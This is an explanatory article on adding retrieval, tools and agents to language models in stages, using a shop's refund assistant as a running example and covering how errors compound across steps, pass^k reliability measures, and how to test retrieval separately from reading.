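# Adding retrieval, tools and agents to language models one stage at a time, and testing each stage before the next

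## The five stages and the rule for moving between them

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers can give users the model alone or build a system around it that looks up documents, calls other software and takes actions. These systems fall roughly into five stages: a plain model, retrieval, tools, a single agent, and a multi-agent system. Later stages usually cost more to run and need more testing. Since late 2024, several companies that sell models, or platforms for running them, have published much the same advice, which is to start at an early stage and move to a later one only when the simpler system falls short.

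### One assistant at five stages

A shop's customer-service assistant can pass through all five stages. It starts as a plain model, which answers only from its training and its prompt (the text that the developers and the customer supply). It will probably give a decent answer to a question about cleaning suede shoes. If a customer asks how long the shop accepts returns, it will answer with whatever shops usually allow, unless the developers have put the shop's policy in the prompt. Its training data also ends at a certain date. OpenAI's tutorial *Building agents* gives late September 2024 as the end of GPT-5's training data, so that model cannot have learned a policy that the shop rewrote in 2025.

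Retrieval supplies the missing policy. The developers split the shop's documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This gives the assistant more information but no ability to act. It can now quote a 30-day limit, but it cannot tell whether this customer's parcel arrived 12 days ago or 40.

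That fact is in the shop's order database, and the assistant reaches it through a tool, a function outside the model that the model can request. The developers describe the function to the model, including the details it needs, such as a customer number and an order number. The model writes a request containing those details. Ordinary code runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then uses the result to write its answer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that act, for instance by updating a customer's record. The difference is large because a mistaken refund moves money, whereas a mistaken lookup makes the assistant's answer wrong.

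The distinction between retrieval and tools is partly a convention. Anthropic's engineering post *Building effective agents* describes retrieval, tools and memory as additions to one basic building block. Document search can also be set up as a tool, so that the model chooses when to search. It still helps to separate the two, because fetching passages changes nothing outside the conversation, while some tools can.

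A whole refund takes several steps, which depend on what the assistant finds along the way. If the customer leaves a digit out of the order number, for example, the lookup fails, and the assistant has to ask again, find the rule for that kind of item, check the delivery date, issue the refund and tell the customer. A single agent does all this in a loop. The model picks an action, code carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until it sends a final reply or reaches a limit such as a maximum number of turns. The agent may have the same tools as before, but the model now decides the order of the steps and when to stop.

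In a multi-agent system, two or more agents divide a task and exchange messages or results. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, a January 2026 post, describes a support agent that needs some facts about an order while diagnosing a technical fault. Another agent reads the full order history, which is more than 2,000 tokens long, and returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The support agent is the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to others and combines what they return. Some designs have no orchestrator. In a telecoms example from Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a triage agent hands billing disputes to one specialist and network problems to another, and the specialist takes over the conversation completely. A single agent with all the same tools could see and do everything the shop's assistant can with either design, but using several agents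 lets developers give each one its own instructions and working memory, and run work in parallel.

### Where control passes from code to the model

The change from tool-using assistant to agent matters most for testing. Anthropic defines a workflow as a system in which code sets the path through model calls and tools in advance, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process.

The shop could build refunds as a workflow. One model call extracts the order number from the customer's message. Code looks up the order, compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit, and either issues the refund or passes the case to a person. A last model call writes the reply. The system uses a model and a payment tool, but the model never decides whether to issue a refund. It could still misread the order number. The workflow can handle the missing digit only if the programmers planned for it.

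Databricks' *Agent system design patterns*, a guide from a company that sells a data platform, says fixed chains are predictable and easy to audit, but developers must change the code to handle any new kind of request. It warns that developers using single agents must guard against repeated or incorrect tool calls. A developer can list and test every path through the refund workflow, but can test an agent only by running it many times and looking at a sample of the paths it takes.

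Vendors sometimes overstate the need for agents. The workflow above can look up an order's status, but Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* gives a support agent doing this lookup as an example of a task that a non-agentic system cannot perform. The workflow cannot, however, respond to a lookup failure that nobody anticipated.

Sources also define "agent" and "workflow" differently, which makes published success rates for "agents" hard to compare. OpenAI's practical guide uses "agent" only for systems in which the model controls execution, and "workflow" for any sequence of steps toward a user's goal, including the steps an agent takes. The company's tutorial applies "agent" more loosely to any system that connects to other systems and acts on a user's input, so the shop's assistant might count as an agent once it had a refund tool. Anthropic's *Common workflow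 patterns for AI agents* (2026) presents workflows as structure that developers place around agents, whereas the company's earlier post contrasted the two. In the narrower sense of a path fixed by code, a workflow is a way of arranging parts rather than a separate stage, and many assistants with retrieval or tools are workflows.

### The rule as its authors state it

Anthropic published the best-known version of the rule in a December 2024 post, which recommended "finding the simplest solution possible, and only increasing complexity when needed". The post added that a single model call with retrieval and a few worked examples is enough for many applications. The programmer Willison repeated the rule as a sensible warning in *Building effective agents*, his blog note of 20 December 2024 about the post.

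The post states the condition in at least two ways that are not equivalent. Its summary says developers should add agentic systems only when simpler solutions fall short. Elsewhere it says they should add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. Developers can check the first condition by testing the system they have, but to check the second they have to build the more complex system and compare the two. Suppose the shop needs 90 percent of refund requests settled correctly and its workflow settles 93 percent. An agent that settles 95 percent would meet the second condition but not the first, because the workflow already does what the shop needs.

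Anthropic's January 2026 post applies the rule to the choice between one agent and several. The company had seen teams spend months building multi-agent systems, then find that better prompting of a single agent worked as well. The post lists three situations that justify several agents: irrelevant material crowds the model's context, parts of the task can run in parallel, or the work calls for specialized tools or instructions. According to the post, several agents usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one. It suggests trying simpler fixes first. For example, an agent that struggles with 15 or 20 tools might do better with a search function that loads tool descriptions on demand. Anthropic expects these thresholds to shift as models improve. Its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives similar advice for the top stage, recommending that teams start with the simplest form of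 coordination that could work and watch where it struggles.

OpenAI's guide advises developers to get as much as they can from a single agent before adding others. It suggests splitting an agent when its prompt is full of conditional branches or it keeps confusing its tools. The guide says overlap between tools matters more than their number, since some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools while others fail with fewer than 10 similar ones. It adds that ordinary deterministic software may be enough instead of an agent, unless a task involves difficult judgment, unwieldy rules or unstructured text. For the choice of model, OpenAI recommends the reverse order. Developers should build the prototype with the most capable model, measure its performance, and then see where smaller models still give acceptable results.

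Databricks ranked three designs from least to most complex (fixed chain, single agent and multi-agent system) and called the single agent a good default. Its newer documentation, the product page *What is Agent Bricks?*, drops the ranking but keeps the advice to start with the least complex design that works. Microsoft's *Start light, scale intentionally* tells readers to select the lightest architecture that fits the users, data, actions and governance requirements. This rule is slightly different because a team could pick the lightest fitting design on paper without ever building the simpler stages.

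These guides agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies are generalizing from their own work and their customers', and none of the guides compares teams that went through every stage with teams that skipped some. The companies may also have read one another's guides.

### Why one framework puts fine-tuning before agents

The vendors' orderings have no rung for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the behavior a developer wants. Lee, Kim and Ryu, in *Before You Build a Multi-Agent System*, a 2026 paper from three researchers in South Korea, put it in the middle. They treat the model as a function. Given an input $X$, a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets) returns a probability for each possible next token, written $f_\theta(X)$. A developer can change $X$, change $\theta$, or build something around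 the function, which they call the harness:

$$H = (\{f_{\theta_i}\}, \{T_j\}, \{R_k\}, \pi)$$

The harness contains models $f_{\theta_i}$, tools $T_j$, retrievers $R_k$ and a controller $\pi$, which selects the components to run at each step. The controller can be a fixed script or a language model. The refund workflow and the refund agent can use the same models, tools and retrievers and differ only in $\pi$. A multi-agent system replaces each model in the harness with an agent that has its own harness.

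| What the developer changes | Methods | When to move on | Matching stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, $X$ | Prompt writing, retrieval | Behavior or quality is still inadequate after careful prompting | Plain model, retrieval |
| Parameters, $\theta$ | Fine-tuning on examples or on preferences | The task needs splitting up, parallel work or live tools | None |
| Harness, $H$ | Tools, agents, longer retrieval pipelines | Top level | Tools, single agent, multi-agent system |

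Fine-tuning comes before the harness because training is a one-time expense, and afterwards each answer is still a single model call. A harness needs little training but adds delay and engineering work to every request. If training costs $F$ and the harness would add $c$ to each request, training becomes cheaper after $F/c$ requests. With invented figures of $2,000 for training and 2 cents per request, that is 100,000 requests. This assumes that either method would solve the problem and that one training run is enough, but Lee and colleagues point out that new information means training again.

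So fine-tuning is a poor way to teach the assistant a returns policy that changes every season, and it cannot give the model access to today's orders. It is better suited to cases where the assistant has the right policy in its prompt but still answers in the wrong tone or in a format that the shop's software cannot read. The vendors probably leave it out because their stages rank systems by what information the model can access and what it can do, and fine-tuning need not add to either.

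The paper is a perspective piece with no experiment of its own. Lee and colleagues call its ordering "a guideline, not a dogma", which is looser than the abstract's phrase about exhausting simpler levels suggests. A harness may be the practical choice when a model is too large for a developer to fine-tune, and some tasks need tools from the start.

### Need and soundness

Fine-tuning can make a stage more reliable without adding another, which shows that the phrase "fall short" is ambiguous. A stage can fall short because it cannot do the task or because it does the task badly. The rule as usually stated conflates two conditions for adding a stage, that the one below cannot do the task (need) and that the one below works reliably enough to build on (soundness).

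The need for a new stage is often obvious without a test. A model with no access to the order database, for example, cannot report on an order. Finding out whether the current stage is sound takes measurement. Suppose the assistant quotes the wrong return period in one conversation out of ten. A team that takes this as a need for something new will add to the system, perhaps with an agent that checks the answers, while a team that takes it as a fault in the current stage will add nothing until it has found the cause. The cause may be an old copy of the policy in the document collection, and a refund agent built before that was fixed would read the same copy and pay refunds based on it. The multi-agent projects that better prompting could have replaced look like the same mistake at a higher stage.

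Vendors' guidance is mostly about need. Microsoft comes closer to addressing soundness when it advises against a fixed chain of agents if early steps may fail or produce poor output and nothing stops later steps from using the errors. But a higher stage can sometimes make up for a weak lower one. For example, an agent that reads an "invalid order number" message can ask the customer for the number again, which makes the failure nearly harmless. A stage can therefore be sound without being perfect, and how reliable it needs to be depends on whether a higher stage can notice its mistakes.

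Engineers held the soundness claim long before language models. Its best-known version comes from John Gall, a pediatrician who wrote about why systems fail. He wrote in *Systemantics* (1975) that a complex system that works has invariably evolved from a simple system that worked, and that one designed from scratch never works and cannot be patched into working. This aphorism, which programmers call Gall's law, is too strong, but Rodney Brooks at MIT turned a similar idea into a construction method in the mid-1980s. The lowest layer of control in his robots avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third made it explore. Brooks debugged each layer on a working robot before adding another, and then left the finished layer unchanged. Higher layers could override signals in lower ones, but the lower ones kept running, so a robot whose exploring layer failed could still avoid walls.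 A shop's assistant has no such protection by default. When an agent replaces the refund workflow, the old code's 30-day check stops running unless the developers build it into the refund tool.

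## How errors combine as stages are added

A refund agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time sounds dependable. But if a refund takes ten steps and one wrong step spoils it, the agent will settle only about 60 percent of refunds correctly. The figure comes from multiplying the chance of getting the first step right by the chance of getting the second right, and so on. For $n$ steps, each with success rate $p$,

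$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps | Steps at which success drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 139 |

Moving up the stages mostly increases $n$, from one step for a plain model to perhaps dozens for an agent.

The last column comes from solving $p^n = s$ for the number of steps at which success falls to $s$, which gives $n = \ln s / \ln p$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to point out that halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test may matter a great deal on a long job.

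Multiplying success rates across steps also magnifies small measurement errors. A team that estimates its success rate per step at 97 percent when the true rate is 95 percent will expect to complete 54 percent of 20-step tasks but will complete only 36 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect with models' confidence in their own answers. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions, and it widened to between 0.36 and 0.53 when confidences were multiplied across chains of four questions.

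### Checking, and what false alarms cost

Write $e = 1 - p$ for the error rate of a step. If a checker catches a share $c$ of the errors and the system repairs every one it catches, the error rate falls to

$$e(1-c).$$

If each step has an error rate of $e = 0.05$ and a share $c = 0.8$ of those errors is corrected, one step in a hundred still goes wrong. Correction raises the chance of getting through 20 steps without an uncorrected error from 36 percent to 82 percent.

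This formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the checker also flags 10 percent of the correct steps. Over 20 steps it will catch 0.8 real errors on average and raise 1.9 false alarms, so about seven alarms in ten are false. If every alarm stops the run and calls a person, only 12 percent of faultless runs finish unaided ($0.9^{20}$). If the system redoes the flagged step instead, it pays for the extra work and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. With $f$ for the share of correct steps flagged and $b$ for the chance that redoing one breaks it, the error rate becomes

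$$e(1-c) + (1-e)fb.$$

At $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.05$, success over 20 steps drops from 82 to 74 percent. At $b = 0.2$, it drops to about 56 percent, which is still better than having no checker, but most of the checker's benefit is lost.

The value of $c$ also depends on the kinds of errors in the answers being checked. A model that checks the shop's answers against the same outdated returns policy used to write them will approve the answers that the policy made wrong. Its catch rate on a mixed set of planted errors would be much higher than its catch rate on errors caused by the policy.

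### Several workers at once

Parallel work follows similar arithmetic. Suppose $n$ workers each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong with probability $e$, and any unchecked error reaches the result. If the errors are independent, the job fails with probability

$$1-(1-e)^n \le ne.$$

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a preprint comparing agent software with gene regulation, Banu (2026) proves that if $n$ agents each err at rate $e$, their combined failure rate is at most $ne$. If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the errors, the bound falls to $n(1-d)e$. In the preprint's example, three agents write parts of a software change, and each errs 10 percent of the time. The merged change fails 27.1 percent of the time without review, and 14.3 percent with a reviewer who catches half the errors.

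The bound of $ne$ holds whether or not the agents' errors are independent. If three agents each fail on 10 percent of jobs, the overall failure rate is 30 percent when they never fail on the same job and 10 percent when they always fail together. Correlated errors are therefore harmless here, and can even help, but they are harmful when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Banu's theorem has no term for false alarms, so it may overstate how much a reviewer helps. The bound also does not cover agents that all attempt the same task and vote, and Banu warns against treating published measurements of error amplification as direct values of the bound.

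### Average success and success every time

Suppose two assistants each settle 80 percent of test cases on average. Assistant A always settles the same 80 percent and fails on the rest, while Assistant B has an 80 percent chance of settling each case. A single run through the test set cannot distinguish them.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced a measure that can. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If task $i$ has success probability $p_i$ and there are $M$ tasks,

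$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k.$$

At $k = 8$, assistant A still scores 80 percent, while B scores $0.8^8$, or 17 percent. On the older measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, B scores higher, at almost 100 percent to A's 80. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where code can test several attempts and keep one that passes, but it does not suit refunds, because a shop cannot issue eight and keep only the right one.

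A's failures are also easier to manage because the developers can find the kinds of cases it can't resolve and send them to a person, whereas B might fail with any customer.

To estimate pass^k for one task from $r$ runs with $y$ successes, testers divide the number of ways to choose $k$ successful runs by the number of ways to choose any $k$ runs, $\binom{y}{k}/\binom{r}{k}$. With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 2$, the estimate is 28/45, or 62 percent.

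Real systems fall between A and B. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite τ-bench results in which GPT-4o solved 61 percent of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25 percent on all of eight attempts. If it had a 61 percent chance of solving each task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only about 2 percent of the time, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time. Pass^k is an average across tasks, so it may barely move when a change makes some tasks more reliable and others less. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore pairs it with tests that compare repeated runs task by task.

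### Where the model departs from measurement

The formula $p^n$ assumes that steps fail independently at a constant rate and that nothing repairs a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline and gives the general form

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-\lambda_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$, the hazard, is the chance that the run first fails at step $t$ if it has not failed before. Holding $\lambda_t$ at $e$ gives back $p^n$.

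Dependence between errors can make the success rate higher or lower than $p^n$. Suppose 90 percent of 20-step runs contain no errors, and half the steps are wrong in the other 10 percent. Average step accuracy is 95 percent, as in the opening example, but 90 percent of runs succeed because the errors are concentrated in the few that fail. If a team measures accuracy only on first steps, and later steps are less accurate, $p^n$ will overestimate the success rate.

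*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) directly tests how errors combine by having agents work through long chains of calls to other software and also attempt each segment as a separate task. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the separate segments. Multiplying that rate over a chain of 20 predicts a pass rate of about 35 percent, but the model achieved 72.7 percent. Some of the gap comes from the grading, which counts only a long chain's final result and the earlier results that later steps need, so an agent can get an intermediate check wrong without penalty. The paper also offers real competence as an explanation, but the published comparison does not separate the two.

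Sinha and colleagues found the opposite problem in a simpler setting. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had the plan and all the facts, and most were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent task success within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong totals rose, which shows that past errors caused new ones. Larger models also made more errors after seeing past ones. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not, so long tasks don't produce this effect in every model. The task is artificial, and its main score counts any mistake as a failure even if the model later corrects it.

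Evidence from more realistic agents supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a first error. Accuracy may have fallen because the last steps of a job are harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* followed agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One set of runs succeeded 51 percent of the time overall but 3 percent when the first error came early. In another set, the figures were 32 and 6 percent. Hard chores would produce both early errors and failures, so the early errors need not have caused the failures.

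The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. That seems about right, so a team should be wary of using a 5-step test to predict how well a 20-step agent will do, whether it expects the prediction to be too high or too low.

### Success against task length

Steps are hard to compare between tasks, so many researchers measure a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each model, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human work. The time horizon would then be the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a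 task would square the success rate. The horizon for 80 percent success would be about a third of the horizon for 50 percent, and the horizon for 99 percent would be about a seventieth of it.

The 80 percent prediction is somewhat too high. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80 percent horizon at between a sixth and a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change. For every model, the fitted hazard fell as tasks got longer. Ord accepted that result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, but noted how little anyone knows about high reliability. The new curve gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, yet both fit the data about equally well.

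The withdrawal may have gone too far. The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. If half the tasks have a 1 percent chance of failure per minute and half have a 10 percent chance, average success is 63 percent at 10 minutes and 47 percent at 20. With a constant hazard across the whole set, 63 percent at 10 minutes would imply only 39 percent at 20. The overall hazard seems to fall because the tasks that have not yet failed are mostly the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

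Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show how the hazard changes within a task, but that repeated runs can, under certain assumptions. The method compares the ordinary success rate with pass^2, the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed, because agreement between runs shows how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the hazard falls within a task for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. That result was less consistent in the newer release, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. Long tasks may also be harder than their human times suggest, which would look the same as a rising hazard in these data. The paper has one author, who reports that AI assistants did much of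 the mathematics and coding.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each, with two agent designs. With the standard design, mean success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks of two hours or more. The drop varied greatly with the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for finished subtasks, software work fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document jobs take a person most of an hour but need only 4 to 8 tool calls, so human time is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

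The paper also claims that success falls faster than $p^n$ predicts, but its figures do not establish this. The argument rests on two of the weaker models. For one, Qwen3 30B, the paper assumes that "long" tasks are about four times the length of short ones and predicts a success rate of 33 percent, but the observed rate is 22 percent. If long tasks were six times the length, the prediction would be 19 percent, which is below the observed rate. The stronger DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 84.8 percent of long tasks, more than the 74 percent or so that the fourfold assumption predicts.

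### Two arguments for testing in order

The points so far don't rule out building every stage at once and then testing the result, but there are two theoretical arguments against it.

Errors at a lower stage can limit the success of the whole system. If a share $u$ of requests picks up an error that no later stage can detect or get around, and the later stages handle a share $q$ of the remaining requests correctly, overall success is $(1-u)q$, which cannot exceed $1-u$. For example, if the shop's outdated policy causes errors in 10 percent of refunds and the agent handles 90 percent of the rest correctly, overall success is 81 percent. Improving the agent to 95 percent raises the total to 85.5 percent, while replacing the policy instead raises it to 90 percent, probably with much less work.

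The argument is sound, but it applies only when later stages cannot detect the earlier error. An agent that can open the shop's current returns page, for example, may notice that the stored copy is out of date. In practice, though, agents may miss errors that the design gives them the means to detect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes.

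The ceiling exists no matter when the team tests, so it is not by itself a reason to test in a particular order. Testing early saves the team the effort of tuning later stages around a fault that nobody has found.

The other argument for testing each stage is that it makes failures easier to trace. Suppose a shop adds retrieval, tools and an agent all at once and finds that 70 percent of refunds come out right. One layer might work 70 percent of the time and the others perfectly, or each might work about 89 percent of the time. Any one, two or all three of the untested layers could be at fault, which gives seven possibilities. If the team had tested retrieval and tools before adding the agent, it would suspect the agent or the way the agent uses them.

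This argument is much weaker if the system records each passage, tool request and result, because a person can then often see where a refund went wrong. The team can also run an ablation, replacing one layer with known correct output to see how much the score improves. A team needs a separate measurement of each layer, and building in order is an easy way to get it. Building in order matters most when the intermediate results are hard to judge or nobody kept them.

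### Sound parts in an unsound whole

Both arguments can lead a team to treat a tested layer as finished. Suppose the shop's retrieval correctly finds that refunds are available for 30 days after delivery, and its order tool correctly returns the dispatch date. Each passes its own test, but an agent that counts the 30 days from dispatch will refuse refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, found across several benchmarks that agents often fail the whole task even when they make most individual tool calls correctly or meet most of the requirements of a travel plan. Some of these failures are expected from $p^n$, since an agent that meets each of 20 requirements 95 percent of the time should produce a perfect plan in about 36 percent of cases. If the success rate is lower than $p^n$, there is a further problem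 in how the parts of the task affect one another.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) isolates such an effect. Its models worked through long series of records while keeping a count, applying rules to each record and recognizing duplicates. They counted without error until the experiment added a block of irrelevant text before every step, after which the count failed in every run. Their handling of individual records hardly changed. When the experiment instead repeated the rules before each step, which was meant to help, the models made errors in recognizing duplicates within 25 steps in every run.

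Retrieved passages, tool descriptions and messages from other agents all add text to a model's prompt, so a new stage can break an ability that passed its test before the stage was added. The combined system therefore still needs testing after each stage has passed, and the combined test should include the earlier stage's old cases. In APIFlow-Bench, long chains succeeded more often than the product of their segments' success rates would predict, but the remaining failures clustered at segments that interacted badly with what earlier segments had left behind, which testing each segment alone would have missed.

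## Adding retrieval and checking what it changes

Retrieval is the first stage that automatically adds text to the prompt, so it is also the first that can make the system worse at something the plain model did well. It has six steps: splitting documents, indexing them, forming a query, ranking passages, inserting the best ones in the prompt, and answering. An error in any of these steps can give a customer the wrong return period, and the answer alone doesn't show which step failed.

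### From documents to an answer

Splitting removes each passage from its context. A line saying that the shop accepts returns within 14 days may come from a page about sale items, but without the page's title, the passage doesn't show that. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, note that splitting typically loses a document's author, date and section headings, which some questions depend on. In one of their tests, the software puts the source paper's title and abstract back around the passages before the model reads them.

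Indexing stores the passages in a searchable form, either as lists of numbers that represent meaning or as a record of the words each passage contains. The typical fault is indexing the wrong material, such as the shop's outdated policy or two versions of the same policy.

A simple system uses the customer's own words as the query, but customers leave things out. For example, "Can I still send these back?" doesn't include a product or a date. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval run by agents, points out that a fixed pipeline depends entirely on this first query. Unlike an agent, it cannot search again when the results are poor.

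The software then scores the passages against the query and keeps the top few. Matching words can miss a passage about refunds when the customer writes "money back", while matching meanings can favor a passage on the right subject with the wrong details. Some systems combine the two rankings, for example with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage at position $r$ on a list $1/(60+r)$ points and adds up its points from both lists. A passage ranked 3rd on one list and 10th on the other scores about 0.030, compared with 0.016 for a passage that ranks first on one list and is missing from the other.

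Ranking is least reliable when a question needs several passages. If a system finds each needed passage 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, then for a question that needs three, it will find at least one 99.9 percent of the time but all three only 73 percent of the time. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern in a collection of 609 news articles, with questions that each needed two to four facts. A team that checks only whether search found something relevant will therefore overestimate how well its search works.

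The last two steps are inserting the passages and answering. Inserting passages makes the prompt longer and may add irrelevant text, and both can cause errors. When answering, the model may misread a passage, combine two passages wrongly, or fill a gap from its training, for example by quoting the return period that most shops use.

### Separating search errors from reading errors

Let $S$ mean that the retrieved passages contain sufficient evidence to answer the question. Then

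$$P(\text{correct}) = P(S)\,P(\text{correct}\mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(\text{correct}\mid \text{not } S).$$

Suppose search finds sufficient evidence for 85 percent of questions. The assistant answers 92 percent of those correctly, and 25 percent of the rest. Overall accuracy is

$$0.85 \times 0.92 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.82.$$

Raising $P(S)$ to 0.95 would bring accuracy to 89 percent. Raising the first conditional probability, which measures how well the model reads good evidence, from 0.92 to 0.96 would bring accuracy to only 85 percent.

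Improving search gains more in this comparison because search has more room to improve, although better reading adds more per point. One extra point of reading accuracy adds 0.85 points overall, because it helps whenever the evidence is there. One extra point of $P(S)$ adds 0.67 points, the difference between 0.92 and 0.25, because the assistant would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. A team should therefore compare the improvements it can realistically make and what each would cost.

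The formula also counts declining to answer the same as giving a wrong answer. In the example, about 11 percent of all questions lack sufficient evidence and do not get a correct answer. The shop can pass these questions to a person if the assistant declines to answer them, but customers get false information if it guesses. Accuracy is 82 percent in both cases.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even a wrong one, so that software can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels in 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. This makes $P(S)$ easy to estimate on real questions, but an outdated returns policy would count as sufficient. The resulting wrong answer would look like a reading error even though the fault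 was in the shop's documents. The shop also needs to check that the passages are current and true.

### Testing with supplied passages

Developers can measure reading separately from search by putting passages in the prompt by hand. They ask the same questions several times with different passages.

| Passages supplied | What the test measures | What the shop wants |
|---|---|---|
| The right ones | Reading under the best conditions | A correct answer |
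| None | What the model already knows | No guess about the shop's own policy |
| Related ones without the answer | Behavior when search fails | A refusal to guess, or a request for details |
| The right ones plus misleading ones | Reading under realistic conditions | A correct answer from the right passage |

The developers then run the full pipeline on the same questions. If the assistant scores 92 percent when given only the right passages and 82 percent with live search, better search can raise the live score by at most about 10 points. The first score probably overestimates $P(\text{correct}\mid S)$, because a live search usually returns other passages too.

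*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models this way on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 4 to 10 percent correctly with no documents and 82 to 92 percent with documents that contained the answer. When the documents also included distractors, accuracy was 20 to 33 percent. A team that ran only the first two conditions would have thought these models nearly ready. The third condition also limited how much evidence for the answer the models received, so distraction may not explain the whole drop.

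Testing with missing evidence matters because retrieval tends to make models decline less often. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 percent, though GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of this drop is expected, since a model with evidence should answer more often. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers when they should have declined.

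An assistant that declined whenever the evidence was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The leading models in that study still answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly, sometimes from memory and sometimes because a passage supplied a fact the model lacked. When the researchers used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to decline, the share of correct answers among the questions answered rose by 2 to 10 percent. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may decline more sensibly, which a team can easily check.

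A separate test uses passages that contain a false answer to measure how far the model relies on retrieved text. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 became steadily less accurate, and more confident in their wrong answers, as the share of misleading material rose. *IRB* (2026), which generates factual tests automatically, found frontier models more robust. When they could already answer correctly without the passage, they tended to keep that answer even when the passage contradicted it.

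That preference is useful for general knowledge but could be harmful in the shop. A model trained on the fact that shops usually allow 30 days might disregard a correct passage that says 45, so the team should include true passages that sound unusual as well as false ones that sound normal.

A model can also answer correctly without using the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues ask models to return the line numbers that support each answer, and give full credit only when both the answer and the lines are right. The gap between this joint score and plain accuracy widened when the text contradicted what models had learned in training. If the shop's assistant answers "30 days" but cites a line about delivery charges, it has probably guessed, and it will keep giving that answer after the policy changes.

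### When retrieval lowers accuracy

Retrieval most clearly lowers accuracy on questions that models can already answer. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four document collections. The software put the top five documents before each question. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8 percent without retrieval. With retrieval, its average ranged from 77.3 percent, using an archive of patients' questions and doctors' replies, to 80.9 percent, using abstracts of medical papers.

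The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama fell from 86.4 to 83.6 percent with textbook passages but rose slightly, to 86.9, with the abstracts. Some of the detailed results are strange. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the larger model scored 89.1 percent alone, 81.1 with textbooks and 91.7 with Yahoo Answers. A figure like that is a poor reason to choose a document collection, but the general lack of improvement is hard to dismiss.

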